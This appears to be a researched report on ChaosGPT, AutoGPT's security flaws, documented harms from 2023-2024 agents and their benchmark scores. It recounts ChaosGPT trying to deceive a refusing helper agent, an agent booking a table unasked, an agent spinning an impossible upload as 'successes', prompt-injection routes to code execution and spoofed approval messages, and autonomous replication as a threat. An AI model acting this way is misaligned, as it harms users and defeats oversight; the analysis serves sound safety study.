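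ChaosGPT then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", as Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reported. In another tweet it told a user that humanity was doomed, and in a third it promised a supporter a reward under its rule. Its plan, which later appeared on YouTube, had included a reminder not to attract the attention of the authorities.

The account had 19 followers in Koebler's report of 7 April and around 2,600 in Vice's second report a few days later. Subsequent articles reported over 7,000 (IFLScience) and about 10,000 (Harrison Dupré). The first video had over 105,000 views when Inquirer Technology wrote about it on 12 April, and Outlook Business later reported about 144,000.

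Twitter eventually banned the account, according to a participant in *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum. The participant gave no date or reason, and was mildly surprised by the ban because they thought the project was obviously a joke. It is also unclear when the operator last ran the program. Harrison Dupré wrote that the bot was "still kicking" because continuous mode keeps an agent going until it achieves its goal. But another forum member pointed out that a program on someone's laptop stops when they switch the laptop off. The two videos and the tweets could have come from a few short sessions.

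### Which model it ran on

ChaosGPT probably ran on GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two models that AutoGPT used. The Decoder reported this but did not explain how it knew. Outlook Business and IFLScience mentioned GPT-4, but they were describing AutoGPT in general. One forum member said that ChaosGPT used "mostly GPT-4", apparently also basing this on AutoGPT in general.

AutoGPT had one setting for a "smart" model, normally GPT-4, and another for a "fast" model, normally GPT-3.5. In a slightly later copy of AutoGPT's code, the function that requests the next action always uses the fast model, and a developer has left a note to change this. Cugunov (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of Auto-GPT and Its Plugins*, likewise explained that the program used the fast model for reasoning and reserved the smart one for tasks such as writing code.

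ChaosGPT may still have used GPT-4. According to the release notes for Auto-GPT version 0.4.4, the smart model would default to GPT-4 "once again", so some earlier version may have used it for planning. The operator could also have changed the settings. But GPT-4 access had a waiting list that spring, and the only direct report indicates that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5.

If that report is right, the helper that refused to research weapons and the main agent that gave it the order ran on the same model with different prompts. The user's prompt described the main agent as a destructive AI, and that alone may have been enough to bypass the model's safety training.

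### What the operator did

IFLScience wrote that the bot turned to humans "by joining Twitter". AutoGPT had no standard command for filling in web forms, so the operator almost certainly opened the account and connected the program to it. The operator also wrote the goals, paid OpenAI for the model's replies and presumably posted the videos.

The program itself chose the search terms, wrote the plans, argued with the helper and composed at least the early tweets. Its role in the later replies is less clear, because AutoGPT had no standard command designed for reading Twitter comments. The operator may have added one or pasted the comments in. Anyone with the account's password could also have typed a tweet by hand. Since the operator chose what to publish, outsiders can't tell how many earlier runs were duller or followed the instructions less closely than the one in the video.

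### What stood between ChaosGPT and its goal

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that ChaosGPT couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. When it researched weapons, it found the name of a famous bomb but no way to get one.

ChaosGPT also had access to very little. One forum member worried that it could hack into a country's nuclear weapons by running its own code. Another replied that most critical systems have passwords and that the AI had no advantage over a typical hacker.

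ChaosGPT also had no money. Its operator paid OpenAI for every request to the model, so even its ability to run "forever" depended on the operator continuing to pay.

Finally, ChaosGPT needed other people, and hardly anyone supported it. Harrison Dupré thought most of its followers were probably voyeurs and found much more derision than praise in the comments. Vice noted that its tweets got fewer than a hundred likes each.

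Removing any one of these obstacles would have changed little. ChaosGPT with a million dollars would still have lacked a workable plan for buying a nuclear weapon, and ten thousand devoted followers would have needed something useful to do. But followers were probably its most realistic route to hurting anyone, since a disturbed person can do harm without a sophisticated plan. IFLScience raised this possibility, citing the Google engineer who had hired a lawyer for the company's chatbot as someone such a program might influence. None of the reports on ChaosGPT describes a follower who acted on its tweets.

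Some coverage ignored all these limits. Dataconomy (2023) said that ChaosGPT might respond to a request for a joke by launching a cyberattack on a nuclear power plant and causing a meltdown. It also cited the bot's threat to use the Tsar Bomba as an example of the "malicious intentions and capabilities" ChaosGPT had demonstrated.

### A joke, a warning or a failed test

A user who shared the first video on AutoGPT's Discord server commented, "This is not funny." Koebler disagreed, and so did most people on OpenAI's forum. They compared ChaosGPT to Professor Chaos from the cartoon *South Park*, and one suggested that it made classic villain mistakes because so much writing about world domination is fiction. Cugunov also treated the task as humorous and credited it with helping AutoGPT go viral.

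ChaosGPT was most likely a joke. Its goals read like a cartoon villain's, and someone seriously planning mass murder would have little reason to put the plans on YouTube. But the operator was anonymous, so the motive remains a guess. The model receives the same text whether or not the user is joking, so if the agent had been capable of carrying out its goals, running it in continuous mode as a joke would have been as dangerous as running it seriously.

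*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* takes the warning more seriously, calling ChaosGPT a glimpse of what more advanced rogue AIs could do, and the Center for AI Safety saw it as an example of the unilateralist's curse. The episode shows that somebody will give a new agent such a goal within days, but not how many people would do so if they expected the agent to succeed. Many people who would tell a program to destroy humanity as a joke, when all it can do is tweet, would presumably stop if the danger were real.

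To show that some people would go ahead anyway, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions Google co-founder Larry Page, who it says regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, and AI scientist Richard Sutton, who has asked why the smartest shouldn't become powerful. Holding such opinions about who should inherit the future is very different from asking an AI to kill everyone. Bengio's examples of people already driven to violence by hatred or cults are better evidence that someone would make that request in earnest.

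One forum member wanted ChaosGPT shut down immediately, arguing that even a slight chance of catastrophe wasn't worth taking. They also suspected that its interest in the Tsar Bomba was an act to make it look harmless. More silly mistakes could not refute this suspicion, because each would count as further evidence of cunning. Shutting down one copy would have achieved little, because anyone could start another.

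Inquirer Technology reported that some news outlets took ChaosGPT as proof that AI is inherently destructive, and rightly countered that the program was only following its user's orders. Even its attempt to deceive the helper is weak evidence about the model's own tendencies, because the user had asked for a manipulative AI. Koebler contrasted ChaosGPT with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources doing so. ChaosGPT doesn't show whether that fear is realistic, because its goal was harmful to begin with. Testing the fear would require giving an agent a harmless goal and seeing whether it chose harmful means.

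Vice's second report concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear" from such tools. This was a fair judgement of the program in the videos, but ChaosGPT's failure to destroy humanity is poor evidence for it, since a clever person with a laptop and a Twitter account would have failed too. Its smaller failures are better evidence. ChaosGPT couldn't persuade a helper to do some research, and it told the people it was supposed to manipulate that it was manipulating them. Even so, this was one user's experiment, probably on the weaker model, with an extremely ambitious goal. An attempt to defraud a few hundred people by email would have been a much better test of how dangerous AutoGPT was in 2023.

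## The harms on record from 2023 and 2024

The most widespread documented problem with AutoGPT in 2023 and 2024 was that it left unused databases running in thousands of accounts at Pinecone, which some users relied on for the agent's long-term memory. Researchers also found serious security flaws in AutoGPT, and developers who ran OpenAI's models in loops sometimes got larger bills than they expected. These problems were much milder than the harms ChaosGPT was told to cause or the automated fraud that commentators had warned about.

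A realized harm is a documented loss to a person or organisation outside a test. A security flaw doesn't count until someone exploits it, and ChaosGPT's threats don't count. Few harms from the 2023 agents meet this definition. Either few occurred, or others went unnoticed or unreported.

### Five security flaws in AutoGPT

Kim and colleagues examined five AutoGPT security flaws listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of flaws in widely used software. They chose the five as representative, so there may be others. Listed flaws usually get a severity score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone has carried one out.

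AutoGPT was supposed to run the model's Python code inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Two of the flaws let code bypass this isolation. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in a European vulnerability database, the first affected people who started AutoGPT with a configuration file from the project's main folder instead of the one in the official instructions. Malicious code in the container could alter that file and take control of the computer the next time the user started AutoGPT.

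The second vulnerability affected people who ran AutoGPT directly on their own computer, while the model's code ran in a temporary container. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), a command added in version 0.4.1 let the model name a file without checking where it would be saved. The model could therefore overwrite Python files elsewhere on the computer, including AutoGPT's own code. Anyone who couldn't update could reduce the risk by running AutoGPT in a virtual machine, which the developers had already recommended for high-security tasks.

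An attacker would normally reach either flaw through prompt injection. In one example, text hidden on a headphone review site got the model to write and run harmful code. GitHub, which issued both CVE entries, assumed when scoring them that an attack would require a user to take part. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assumed it would not, which is one reason its scores were slightly higher. Both assumptions are reasonable, because AutoGPT asked the user for approval by default but not in continuous mode.

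The third flaw undermined the approval step. AutoGPT's terminal window used colours to mark different kinds of message, including those that users needed to read before approving a command. According to the CVE Program's *System logs spoofable in Auto-GPT via ANSI control sequences* (2023), a malicious website could get the model to repeat hidden formatting codes that made the terminal display misleading messages. The flaw scored only 3.1, since an attacker could mislead the user but not directly read or destroy anything. But Kim and colleagues point out that a false message could trick someone into approving a harmful action, or hide commands that had already run. The low score probably understates the problem, because AutoGPT's main safeguard was a person reading that window.

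The two flaws published in 2024 were reported through huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. One of them didn't depend on the language model, so even a model immune to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented it. The CVE Program's *CSRF to RCE in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2024) explains that AutoGPT 0.5.0 accepted instructions through a server without properly checking where they came from, a mistake web developers have made for decades. If a user visited a malicious website while AutoGPT was running, the site could send it commands through the user's browser.

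The other flaw was in how AutoGPT checked system commands, the instructions that a program gives directly to the operating system. AutoGPT compared these with a list of allowed or forbidden commands. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-1881* (2024), it looked only at the first word, so an attacker could get a forbidden command past the check. Kim and colleagues add that the model might do the same by accident while writing a complicated command for a legitimate task. Huntr scored the flaw 8.8, while NVD's *CVE-2024-1881* gives it 9.8, which counts as critical.

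| CVE number | Kind of flaw | Severity | Published | Fixed in | Weakness left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-37273 | Code can escape its container | 8.1 (NVD: 8.8) | 13 July 2023 | 0.4.3 | Prompt injection |
| 2023-37274 | Code can overwrite files outside the agent's folder | 7.6 (NVD: 7.8) | 13 July 2023 | 0.4.3 | Prompt injection, exposure of data |
| 2023-37275 | Websites can cause misleading messages | 3.1 | 13 July 2023 | 0.4.3 | Formatting codes that the filter misses |
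| 2024-1879 | Websites can send the agent commands | 8.8 | 6 June 2024 | 0.5.1 | Attacks from other software on the same computer |
| 2024-1881 | Weak check on system commands | 8.8 (NVD: 9.8) | 6 June 2024 | 0.5.1, according to NVD | Prompt injection, commands that get past the check |

The CVE entries for the 2024 flaws list the fixed version as 5.1 or 5.1.0. This is almost certainly an error for 0.5.1, where NVD's list of affected versions ends.

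Most of the fixes limited what an attacker could do after hijacking the model. For example, AutoGPT's developers made the container's configuration file read-only, but a web page could still trick the model into trying to change it. Kim and colleagues found that none of the five fixes addressed the root cause of prompt injection. They also found that current versions of AutoGPT still check only the first word of a system command, although the CVE entry describes the flaw as fixed.

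Kim and colleagues recommend scanning web pages for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and tracking which outputs depend on untrusted text so that AutoGPT doesn't run those as code. As Willison described in 2023, attackers will look for whatever a scanning filter misses. Tracking is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. But an agent that can't act on anything it finds on the web is much less useful, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that existing tracking methods can be slow or restrict agents too much.

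### Whether anyone exploited the flaws

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assessed all five flaws between July and October 2024. It listed exploitation as "none" for the three from 2023. For the two from 2024 it listed "poc", or proof of concept, which means that someone had shown publicly how an attack could work. It didn't give any of the five the label "active", which it uses when it has evidence of real attacks. It also judged that attackers couldn't easily automate the exploitation of any of them.

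These assessments are some evidence against widespread attacks, but they aren't conclusive. CISA's rating of "none" should mean that no public demonstration exists either, yet the researchers who found the 2023 container flaw had published an article explaining how to exploit it. If CISA missed that article, it could easily have missed an attack on a hobbyist's laptop. Most evidence of exploitation comes from organisations that monitor their own networks or hire someone to do it, whereas many AutoGPT users were people trying it at home.

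GCVE also shows a forecast of how likely someone is to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The forecast was 0.05% in June 2026 for the first container flaw and 1.4% in November 2026 for the flaw in the command check. These figures are weak evidence of the risk in 2023 and 2024, when more people were running the affected versions.

A successful attacker might not have gained much, because in 2023 few people had given AutoGPT access to much worth stealing. The most valuable things on a typical user's computer were probably saved passwords and the OpenAI key, which an attacker could have used to run up charges. To get them, the attacker had to lure an AutoGPT agent to a particular page and hope that the model correctly followed the instructions hidden there. Ordinary malware could reach far more people. The flaws were still serious for anyone who relied on AutoGPT.

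### Abandoned databases and unexpected bills

According to Pinecone's *Inactive-index policy for Auto-GPT indexes*, an undated notice to customers, AutoGPT created an index, or searchable store, in the user's account at the start of each session and loaded a few embeddings into it. When the session ended, it deleted the data but left the empty index running. Pinecone found "many thousands of accounts" with indexes that their owners hadn't meant to keep.

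Pinecone contacted paying customers who used AutoGPT and told those who had recently upgraded to check for unexpected charges, but it didn't say how large the charges were. Pinecone bore the cost of the empty indexes on free accounts. It began archiving AutoGPT's indexes after 24 hours of inactivity instead of the usual seven days. It also supported a proposal, which AutoGPT's developers adopted, to store the agent's memory on the user's computer by default.

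The abandoned indexes meet the definition of a realized harm, though each customer probably lost little. The ordinary code around GPT-4 caused the harm by cleaning up only part of what it had created, and it would have left the same indexes behind even if the model had made no mistakes. Of the accidents predicted that spring, this was closest to the surprise bill, but commentators had expected that bill to come from OpenAI.

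The notice is also rare evidence of how many people ran AutoGPT. An abandoned index shows that someone started a session, so thousands of people must have run it. The true total was higher because many others ran it without Pinecone.

OpenAI's charges were the loss that Etzioni had considered most immediate. First-hand accounts that include a figure are scarce, and O'Dell's bill was tiny.

A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Function Call Loop burned through my budget*, describes larger losses, though from developers' own programs rather than AutoGPT. In a function call, the model sends the developer's code a request and receives the result, much as AutoGPT's model requested a command. Each round costs money, so the charges grow until something stops the exchange. One poster's bill was $60 above the spending limit they had set. Another wrote that many people had the same problem and that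 they had been trying to contact OpenAI for two weeks. A later post reported that OpenAI had applied credits for the unexpected usage.

An AutoGPT agent sending GPT-4 two full-length requests a minute could have spent $60 in about two hours. The thread also shows a weakness in the developers' advice to set spending limits, because a limit doesn't help much if the provider lets the bill go past it. The reported loss was minor, and OpenAI apparently refunded it.

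An endless loop does little harm if someone is watching. When BabyAGI kept returning to its first task, Piltch lost some time before he stopped it. It can be hard to decide when to stop an agent, because a stuck one looks much like one that just needs more tries. O'Dell recalled in The New Atlantis that AutoGPT's Google searches for restaurants didn't work at first. It changed its code, tried another search engine with new queries, and ran the program again until it got results. A user who has seen repeated attempts work once has a reason to let the next loop continue.

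### Actions that users hadn't asked for

O'Dell's account of a restaurant booking is the clearest first-hand report of an AutoGPT agent exceeding its instructions, though the booking may never have existed. AgentGPT, the browser version, stayed within its instructions when given the same request, providing a list of restaurants and suggesting a website where he could book.

AutoGPT had written that it would check back closer to the date, but O'Dell deleted the program before it could. If the reservation was real, the restaurant might have held a table for two people who never came. It would have lost one table's business for the evening, and the owner would have had no reason to suspect an AI agent.

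A similar problem makes it hard to document harm from wrong output. Piltch noticed AutoGPT's invented privacy policy because he was reviewing the program and checked its work. According to Fortune (2023), other people posted videos of BabyAGI finding sales prospects for a business, and used AutoGPT to research products. If one of these agents made up a fact about a product, a customer might have bought something unsuitable, or a business might have stocked the wrong item. They might not have traced the mistake to the agent, especially if an employee had copied its answer into a report.

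Evidence of lost files is even weaker. Under the developers' disclaimer in the *Auto-GPT* README, users were solely responsible for decisions based on AutoGPT's output, so someone who lost a folder had no refund to claim and had probably ignored a warning. The disclaimer makes complaints less likely, but it doesn't show that anyone lost files.

### What the incident databases collected

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, was already collecting cases about language models when AutoGPT appeared. Lam (2023), in *ChatGPT Incidents and Issues*, described an "influx" of ChatGPT incidents that January and sorted them by type of harm, beginning with academic dishonesty. The database entry *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs* describes a bug that made ChatGPT produce gibberish, which confused and worried users until OpenAI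 fixed it. Since the editors accepted a case this minor, they would surely have accepted a news report that AutoGPT had emptied someone's bank account.

That spring, the database's editors highlighted trends involving other technologies. Schwartz and Lam (2023), in *AI Incident Roundup*, singled out false accusations and impersonation in April. People had used cloned voices to pose as victims' relatives and ask for money, to break into a government system, to make false emergency calls and to imitate musicians. In their roundup for May and June, they pointed to factual errors and political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

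The monthly roundups leave out many cases, so the database could contain a report about AutoGPT or BabyAGI that they don't mention. But the April list shows that criminals were already making money from AI that spring, using tools that did one thing convincingly. A cloned voice only has to fool someone for the length of a phone call. A person still chooses the victim, tells the story and collects the money, all of which an agent running the whole fraud would also have had to do.

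The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system results in actual harm, and a "hazard" as one that is only potentially harmful. By this definition, ChaosGPT was at most a hazard, unless one of its followers acted on its tweets. The security flaws in AutoGPT would also be hazards until someone exploited them.

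Some entries combine a demonstration with a real loss. OECD's *ChatGPT Misused for Malware Creation and Subscription Scams* (2022) reports that security researchers had shown OpenAI's models could write malicious code and phishing emails. It also reports that deceptive apps had used ChatGPT's name to trap people in expensive subscriptions. Only the second part describes people losing money, and those scams relied on ChatGPT's fame rather than its capabilities.

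The same trick would have worked with AutoGPT, which was famous, free and awkward to install. A fraudster could have charged for a fake "easy" version without running an agent. Such a scam would count as a harm connected to the 2023 agents, but it wouldn't support the prediction that agents themselves would commit fraud.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft found in 2024

Companies that supply language models can see some misuse that never reaches the news. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had investigated five hacking groups linked to governments, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed the accounts, which the groups had used to look up public information, translate documents, fix code and draft text that was probably meant for phishing emails.

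The two companies had different evidence but reached similar conclusions. OpenAI could examine what the account holders had asked its models, while Microsoft had followed the same groups for years through their attacks on its customers. OpenAI thought its models gave these hackers only a limited advantage over existing tools, and Microsoft hadn't found any significant attack that used the models it was monitoring.

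In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year, including covert propaganda campaigns. It said it had seen no sign that its models had enabled a breakthrough in writing new malware or attracting a large audience. The people it described mostly used the models for parts of an operation and did the rest themselves.

That pattern makes sense, because a hacker can correct a chatbot's mistakes, whereas an agent has to catch its own. The reports don't cover what people did with open models on their own computers, because OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't inspect it. Both companies also had a commercial interest in portraying the danger as manageable, although publishing cases of misuse at all made them more credible.

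### Which harms could have stayed hidden

A harm reaches the public record only if someone notices it, realises that an agent was involved and tells somebody who will publish it. This is much more likely for some kinds of harm than for others. If an agent had caused a long power cut, investigators would have looked for the cause. A small business owner who made a bad decision because of a false sales figure might never have asked where the figure came from.

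The less likely a harm is to be recorded, the less an empty record tells us about how often it happened. Suppose harms of a certain kind happen independently, and each has a probability q of being recorded. If the expected number of harms is H, the expected number of recorded harms is qH, and the chance that none are recorded is about e^(−qH). This chance falls to 5% when qH is 3, so an empty record is good evidence that H is below about 3/q. That limit is six for a disaster with a 50% chance of being recorded, and 3,000 for a minor loss with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

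News coverage in 2023 made large harms hard to miss. Vice wrote about ChaosGPT when it had 19 followers, and other outlets reported on its tweets for weeks. Journalists who considered those tweets newsworthy would very likely have reported an AutoGPT agent that stole a million dollars. The absence of such stories is strong evidence that nothing of the kind happened, or at least that nobody recognised it.

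The same reasoning doesn't apply to small harms. According to Digital Watch's *OECD releases AI Incidents Monitor to address AI challenges with evidence-based policies*, the OECD's monitor scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million articles a day, but an unexpected $60 bill won't appear in them unless a journalist writes about it. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the data as a measure of coverage and finds that attention to some kinds of harm rises while attention to others declines or comes and goes. Agents were fashionable in April 2023, so a minor accident was more likely to be reported then than a year later.

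Pinecone's notice shows how a widespread problem can go undetected. Thousands of people had left an index running, and those on free accounts had no bill to alert them. Pinecone found the pattern because it ran the servers and could compare accounts. Without its notice, the public record might have contained only a few complaints about unexplained charges.

Fraud is harder to attribute. Someone who receives a phishing email can't tell whether a person, a chatbot or an agent wrote it, and the police seldom find the sender. Some criminals may well have tried AutoGPT in 2023, but the difficulty of detecting such fraud isn't evidence that it happened, and a fraudster who only wanted text could get it more easily from a chatbot. The agents worked so poorly that they are unlikely to have carried out large-scale fraud successfully, though the record alone can't rule it out.

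Data theft through prompt injection could also have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place and few users kept logs that would have revealed the theft. But attackers in 2023 had little reason to set traps for such a small group of people, and other methods were more reliable. This argument became weaker once companies connected agents to email and customer records.

The largest category of unrecorded harm is probably errors that people acted on. Piltch's session produced two false statements on a website for an invented company, and users with real companies had less reason to check every page. Each mistake might have wasted a few minutes or a few hundred dollars. Even thousands of them would barely appear in the databases, because the person who made the decision would normally take the blame.

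The number of users also limits what the absence of disasters can show. If 10,000 people ran AutoGPT and none of them caused a disaster that would certainly have made the news, the calculation above puts the risk at less than about three in 10,000 per user. At that rate, ten million users could still cause 3,000 disasters. The lack of recorded disasters shows that AutoGPT did little serious damage at the scale on which people used it in 2023, but not that a much more popular agent would have been safe.

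OpenAI was in the best position to find out more. AutoGPT sent the same long system message with every request, so OpenAI could in principle have identified its users' traffic, counted the runs and checked a sample for harmful goals or costly loops. It could not have seen what happened on users' computers or known whether users believed the answers. But even a rough count of runs would have given researchers a total to compare the reported harms with, which they can't get from news reports.

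## How the 2023 agents scored when tested

The first evidence about AutoGPT and BabyAGI came from people who ran them for an afternoon and wrote about it. Better evidence came between June and December 2023, when researchers published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. They ran AutoGPT on some benchmarks and simpler GPT-4 agents on others. Most of the benchmarks measured whether agents were useful, and only one major test, by a group called ARC Evals, was designed to measure whether they were dangerous.

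### Reviews and a much-quoted error rate

AutoGPT invented a privacy policy and test users when Avram Piltch tried it for Tom's Hardware, and it made other errors too. Its Windows 11 tutorial confused the Start menu with a separate program called Start11 and put the menu in the bottom-left corner, although Windows 11 centres it by default. While building a website for Piltch, AutoGPT planned to upload the pages to a server, although it had no login details and, as far as he knew, no way to upload anything. It then proposed to focus on its "successes" with the transfer. When Will Knight, a writer at Wired, asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, it couldn't do so accurately.

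Reviews like these are good for identifying the kinds of mistakes an agent makes, but they can't show how often it makes them, because each reviewer tried only a few tasks of their own choosing.

In an interview reported by VentureBeat, Daniel Jeffries put the rate of reasoning failures at 15–30%. The article includes no test to support the figure, and it's unclear what he counted as one failure. If he meant a single step, and steps fail independently, AutoGPT would finish a ten-step task between 3% and 20% of the time. If he meant a whole task, it would succeed 70–85% of the time, which would have made it a fairly good assistant. The benchmark results rule out the whole-task reading for all but very easy tasks.

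### AutoGPT goes shopping

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested AutoGPT in two simulated environments. The first, WebShop, is an imitation online shop with over a million products copied from Amazon. The agent must find and buy a requested product, such as a faux-leather folding storage box measuring 60 by 40 by 40 cm for under $160. It succeeds only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all match the request.

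GPT-4 was expensive to run, so the researchers used only the first 50 requests. AutoGPT got 24% of them right with GPT-4, 14% with Anthropic's Claude and 12% with GPT-3.5. It got none right with Vicuna, a free model, because Vicuna couldn't produce replies in the required format.

Yang and colleagues compared AutoGPT with a much smaller system that other researchers had trained specifically for WebShop. That system scored 22.7%, and they concluded that AutoGPT outperformed it. But the difference is less than one purchase in 50 requests, and they ran AutoGPT only once, so a tie is a fairer description. A tie was still impressive, since nobody had trained GPT-4 for WebShop.

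AutoGPT bought something in 34 of the 50 cases, and 22 of those purchases were wrong. Commentators had worried about agents buying things their users didn't want, and this test was the closest anyone came to measuring that risk in 2023. If someone had let AutoGPT shop unsupervised with a credit card, results like these would have meant many unwanted purchases.

The second environment, ALFWorld, is a text game about household chores. A typical instruction is to heat a mug and put it on the countertop, and the player has to work out the steps, such as finding the mug and a way to heat it. AutoGPT with GPT-4 completed 65 of 134 games (48.5%), compared with 30.6% for a system trained on the game. This lead is substantial, especially as AutoGPT had only 35 steps per game and the trained system had 50.

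With GPT-3.5, AutoGPT completed only 10 of the 134 games. ChaosGPT probably ran on GPT-3.5, and so did some of the hobbyists' agents that spring. People who judged AutoGPT by those runs therefore saw a much weaker agent than AutoGPT running on GPT-4.

AutoGPT also had some help in these tests. The researchers described each available action to the model and added one to three worked examples, since it did poorly without them. In some runs they also gave it suggestions from the trained systems. With five suggestions at a time, GPT-4's score on WebShop rose to 32%. In ALFWorld the suggestions were often repetitive or misleading. GPT-4 rejected 85% of them and scored slightly higher than it had without suggestions, but they lowered GPT-3.5's score from 7.5% to 3%.

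Yang and colleagues didn't ask any people to do the same tasks, so their results show how AutoGPT compared with other software but not with a human shopper. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper presenting a rival framework, reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for using MiniWoB++, a test made up of browser tasks.

### GAIA and the human comparison

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), published in November, made the most direct comparison between AutoGPT and people. It contains 466 questions for AI assistants that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. One asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients between January and May 2018, according to a US government health website. The person who wrote the question needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90.

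Each question has one short correct answer, so a computer can do the marking. Level 1 questions usually take at most five steps and one tool, such as a web browser. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either. The results were as follows:

| Who answered | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245 questions) | Level 3 (75 questions) |
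|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins picked by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT's percentages work out to about 22 correct answers out of 466, compared with about 20 for GPT-4 alone, so the loop, web access and memory together gained it about two questions. Mialon and colleagues describe AutoGPT's results as disappointing even on Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, but by their own figures it scored slightly higher there. Its result on Level 2 was the real disappointment, with one correct answer out of 245, because agents are meant to handle questions with several dependent steps.

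It wasn't quick either. AutoGPT took an average of 7.6 minutes over a Level 1 question, and people took 6.8.

The best AI score depended on human help. For each question, a researcher guessed which plugins GPT-4 would need and switched them on. This roughly tripled the number of correct answers, to about 68. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools, so part of the gap between their scores comes from a person having chosen GPT-4's plugins well at the start.

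One of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT, so the low score is unlikely to reflect hostility. The researchers suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 lowered its score, and said it would need testing again. The human score is probably a little too high, because they removed or repaired questions on which people disagreed and then counted only people's answers to the valid ones. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 92% for people and 5% for AutoGPT.

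GAIA's tasks required agents to find information, but not to post a comment, upload a file or book anything, so the benchmark doesn't measure danger directly. Still, an agent that can't find an enrolment figure by following a few web pages would also struggle to research someone to defraud.

All these scores are now out of date. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists an agent running Claude Opus 4 that scored 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions. By late 2026, public models could complete some test tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

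### GPT-4 without AutoGPT

A low score for AutoGPT could mean that GPT-4 was a poor basis for an agent or that AutoGPT was a poor framework. Two other benchmarks help show which, because their researchers ran GPT-4 in simple loops of their own instead of AutoGPT.

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and an online store's back office. Agents could change things on these sites and were scored on whether the requested change had happened. For example, if the task was to ask a forum whether you need a car in New York, a program looked for the post in the right section. The 812 tasks included deleting a scammer's reviews and finding out when the user last bought shampoo.

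The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students tried a sample of 170 and completed 78.24%, averaging just under two minutes per task. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone.

Some of the tasks were impossible, and the researchers first told GPT-4 to stop if it thought it had met one. It then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Removing the instruction raised its score to 14.41%. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey published in October 2023, gave a different figure for GPT-4's best result, 10.59%. Zhou and colleagues' results imply that about 4% of the tasks were impossible, so an agent that gave up immediately on every task would have scored about 4%, which is not far below GPT-4's scores.

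GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The researchers had written many of the tasks as variations on a template, such as making a copy of one software project or of every project belonging to Facebook. GPT-4 completed every variation of only four of the 61 templates they examined, so seeing it do a task once gave little reason to trust it with a similar one. This helps explain how impressive demonstrations and scathing reviews could both be accurate.

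In August 2023, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) compared 27 models in eight environments, without testing people for comparison. GPT-4 came first in six of them. It completed 78% of the household tasks, 42.4% of the operating-system tasks and 32% of the database tasks. In a guessing game based on riddles, it uncovered only 16.6% of the solution on average. The researchers were surprised by how capable some of the best models were, but they still judged that GPT-4 was not yet a "practically usable agent".

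The household tasks came from ALFWorld, the game in which AutoGPT with GPT-4 had scored almost 30 points lower, at 48.5%. The gap suggests that AutoGPT kept GPT-4 from performing as well as it could, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because Liu and colleagues used only 50 games and a different prompt. But GPT-4 also did badly on WebArena, in a loop that researchers had built for the purpose, so both the model and the framework were probably at fault.

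AgentBench also showed that free models were far behind GPT-4 in August. The gap was relevant to safety because OpenAI's power to cut off a runaway agent would stop mattering once free models were as good. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall, and the best free model tested, Code Llama, scored 0.96. Meta's largest Llama 2 model completed 2% of the household tasks. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test free models above a certain size, so a slightly better one may have existed. Even so, an agent that had to run on a free model in 2023 would have been far less capable than AutoGPT with GPT-4, which was already not very capable.

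### ARC Evals and agents that copy themselves

ARC Evals, now called METR, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit. Its researchers wanted to know whether an AI agent could keep running without its owner by making money, using it to get more computing power, installing itself on new machines and changing its approach when something failed. They called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". They chose it because if a system can keep multiplying outside human control, nobody can easily put a limit on the harm it might eventually do.

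In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. They chose tasks easier than surviving outside a test environment, so an agent that failed most of them almost certainly couldn't replicate, though passing them all wouldn't have proved that it could.

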